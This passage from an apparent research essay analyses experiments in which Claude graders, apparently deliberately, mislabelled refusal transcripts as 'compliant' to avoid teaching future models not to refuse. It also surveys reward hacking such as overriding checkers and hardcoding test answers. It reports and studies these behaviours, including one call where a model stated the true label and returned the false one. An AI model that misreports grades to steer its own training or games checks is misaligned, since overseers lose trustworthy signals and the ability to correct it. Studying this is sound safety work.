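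In the standard version, the prompt stated that non-compliant transcripts would be used as negative examples in training, which would discourage future models from refusing. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. In one call, it wrote that the literal answer was "non-compliant", noted what that label would teach future models, and returned "compliant". A second version reversed the consequence, so that "compliant" transcripts would be the negative examples. A third left out the sentence about consequences.

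The table applies each test to this case. The figures are for Mythos Preview unless it names another model.

| Test | What the experiment found | Bearing on the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | It mislabelled most transcripts | None |
| Change of context | Mislabelling was most common when the true label would count against refusing | Weak, because learned responses generalise |
| Timing against a base rate | 85.6% wrong, against 27.8% with no stated consequence | Strong evidence against coincidence |
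| Tailoring | 16.7% wrong when the consequence was reversed; for Opus 4.8, a fall from 74.4% to 3.3% | Strong evidence against a fixed habit of excusing refusals |
| New method when the target adapts | Under a stricter grading rule, 6.7% wrong, but 75.6% without a valid label, mostly refusals to grade | Suggests a steady aim, though it pursued the aim openly |
| Many means to one result | Claude graders redefined "operator", appealed to higher guidelines or declined to answer | Moderate evidence of an aim |
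| Success at the first attempt | Each call started afresh | Rules out practice during the experiment, but not in training |
| Never described in training text | Only Anthropic could search the text | Open |
| Never rewarded in training | Only Anthropic could search the scores | Open |
| Never produced before | An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, mislabelled 62.2% | Not new among Claude models |
| Counter-deception | Some Claude graders wrote that the prompt was trying to manipulate training | Weak, since they may have been repeating a familiar suspicion |
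| Confusion | With an option to decline, Sonnet 4.6 still mislabelled 26.7%; no Claude grader exceeded 3.3% when the consequence was reversed | Strong evidence against simple confusion |

The reversal is the most informative result. Only the use of the label changed; the transcripts and correct answers stayed the same. A grader that was just confused about what counts as compliance should have made about as many mistakes in both versions. Mythos Preview did show some confusion, mislabelling more than a quarter of the transcripts when no consequence was stated, and its reasoning in those cases usually found a loophole in the grading rule. But confusion doesn't explain the extra 58 percentage points.

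The experiment directly changed the label's expected effect, so planning is the best explanation for many of Mythos Preview's wrong labels. Planning is less clear for Opus 4.8, which gave the correct label in 92.2% of calls once the rule was strict. It seems to have favoured a convenient reading when the rule allowed one, as the rule-trained models did with their small weapon. Neither model needed to know what a person would believe, because knowing what the training process does with a label would be enough.

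The experiment's 90 calls covered only 18 transcripts, so they amount to fewer than 90 independent observations. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about matters that Claude models often treat as morally important, so the much lower rates for GPT-5.5 (11.1%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (1.1%) don't show that those models would label honestly when their own concerns were at stake. The experiment also didn't test whether graders would stop mislabeling if someone were going to check the labels, which is probably the first change Whiten and Byrne would have asked for.

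### Familiar plans and new habits

Suppose that Anthropic searched its training records and found that it had often rewarded Claude for describing ethical refusals as compliant. That could explain why Mythos Preview made mistakes even when nothing depended on the label, but not why reversing the consequence changed the label so often. As with animals, a history of reward for an act is only weak evidence that the act was not planned.

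Even if the search found nothing, the mislabelling could still have spread from something else that training rewarded. The Olmo models framed innocent managers, though the worst behaviour training had rewarded was cheating on code. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned to cheat in a number puzzle by overriding the checker. They later cheated on a coding benchmark by a different method, writing in the answers to the tests they could see. For one model, Qwen3-8B, the rate of this cheating rose from 3% to 17% after the rewards. A new context, or even a new technique, is therefore only modest evidence of a plan.

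It is harder to tell how far a learned behaviour will generalise in a language model than in an animal. With a pigeon, an experimenter can measure how far pecking spreads from one colour to others. Jose and Stastny's models learned the same cheats for the same rewards, but whether misbehaviour spread depended on one added instruction about what the cheating meant. A model may also generalise between two tasks that look nothing alike because of how text has described them. For the habit explanation to be testable, sceptics have to name the reward responsible, so that someone can train a copy of the model without it and see whether the deception disappears.

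Even a successful test of that kind wouldn't settle whether the deception was planned, because reward may strengthen planning itself. A model that is rewarded for looking for weaknesses in its tests might become generally more inclined to choose acts for their effects. Its later deceptions would then be both learned and planned, a possibility Heyes raised about animals.

Yudelson and colleagues looked for something like this general disposition and mostly found a set of particular tricks. In unfamiliar tasks, their models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped, even when a little exploration would have revealed a better one. In a maze task, models succeeded the few times they found the file that calculated their score, which showed how to exploit it, but they usually didn't look very hard. Some of the first exploits may have been new to the model, but a model with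 a plan would have had a reason to keep looking when those exploits failed.
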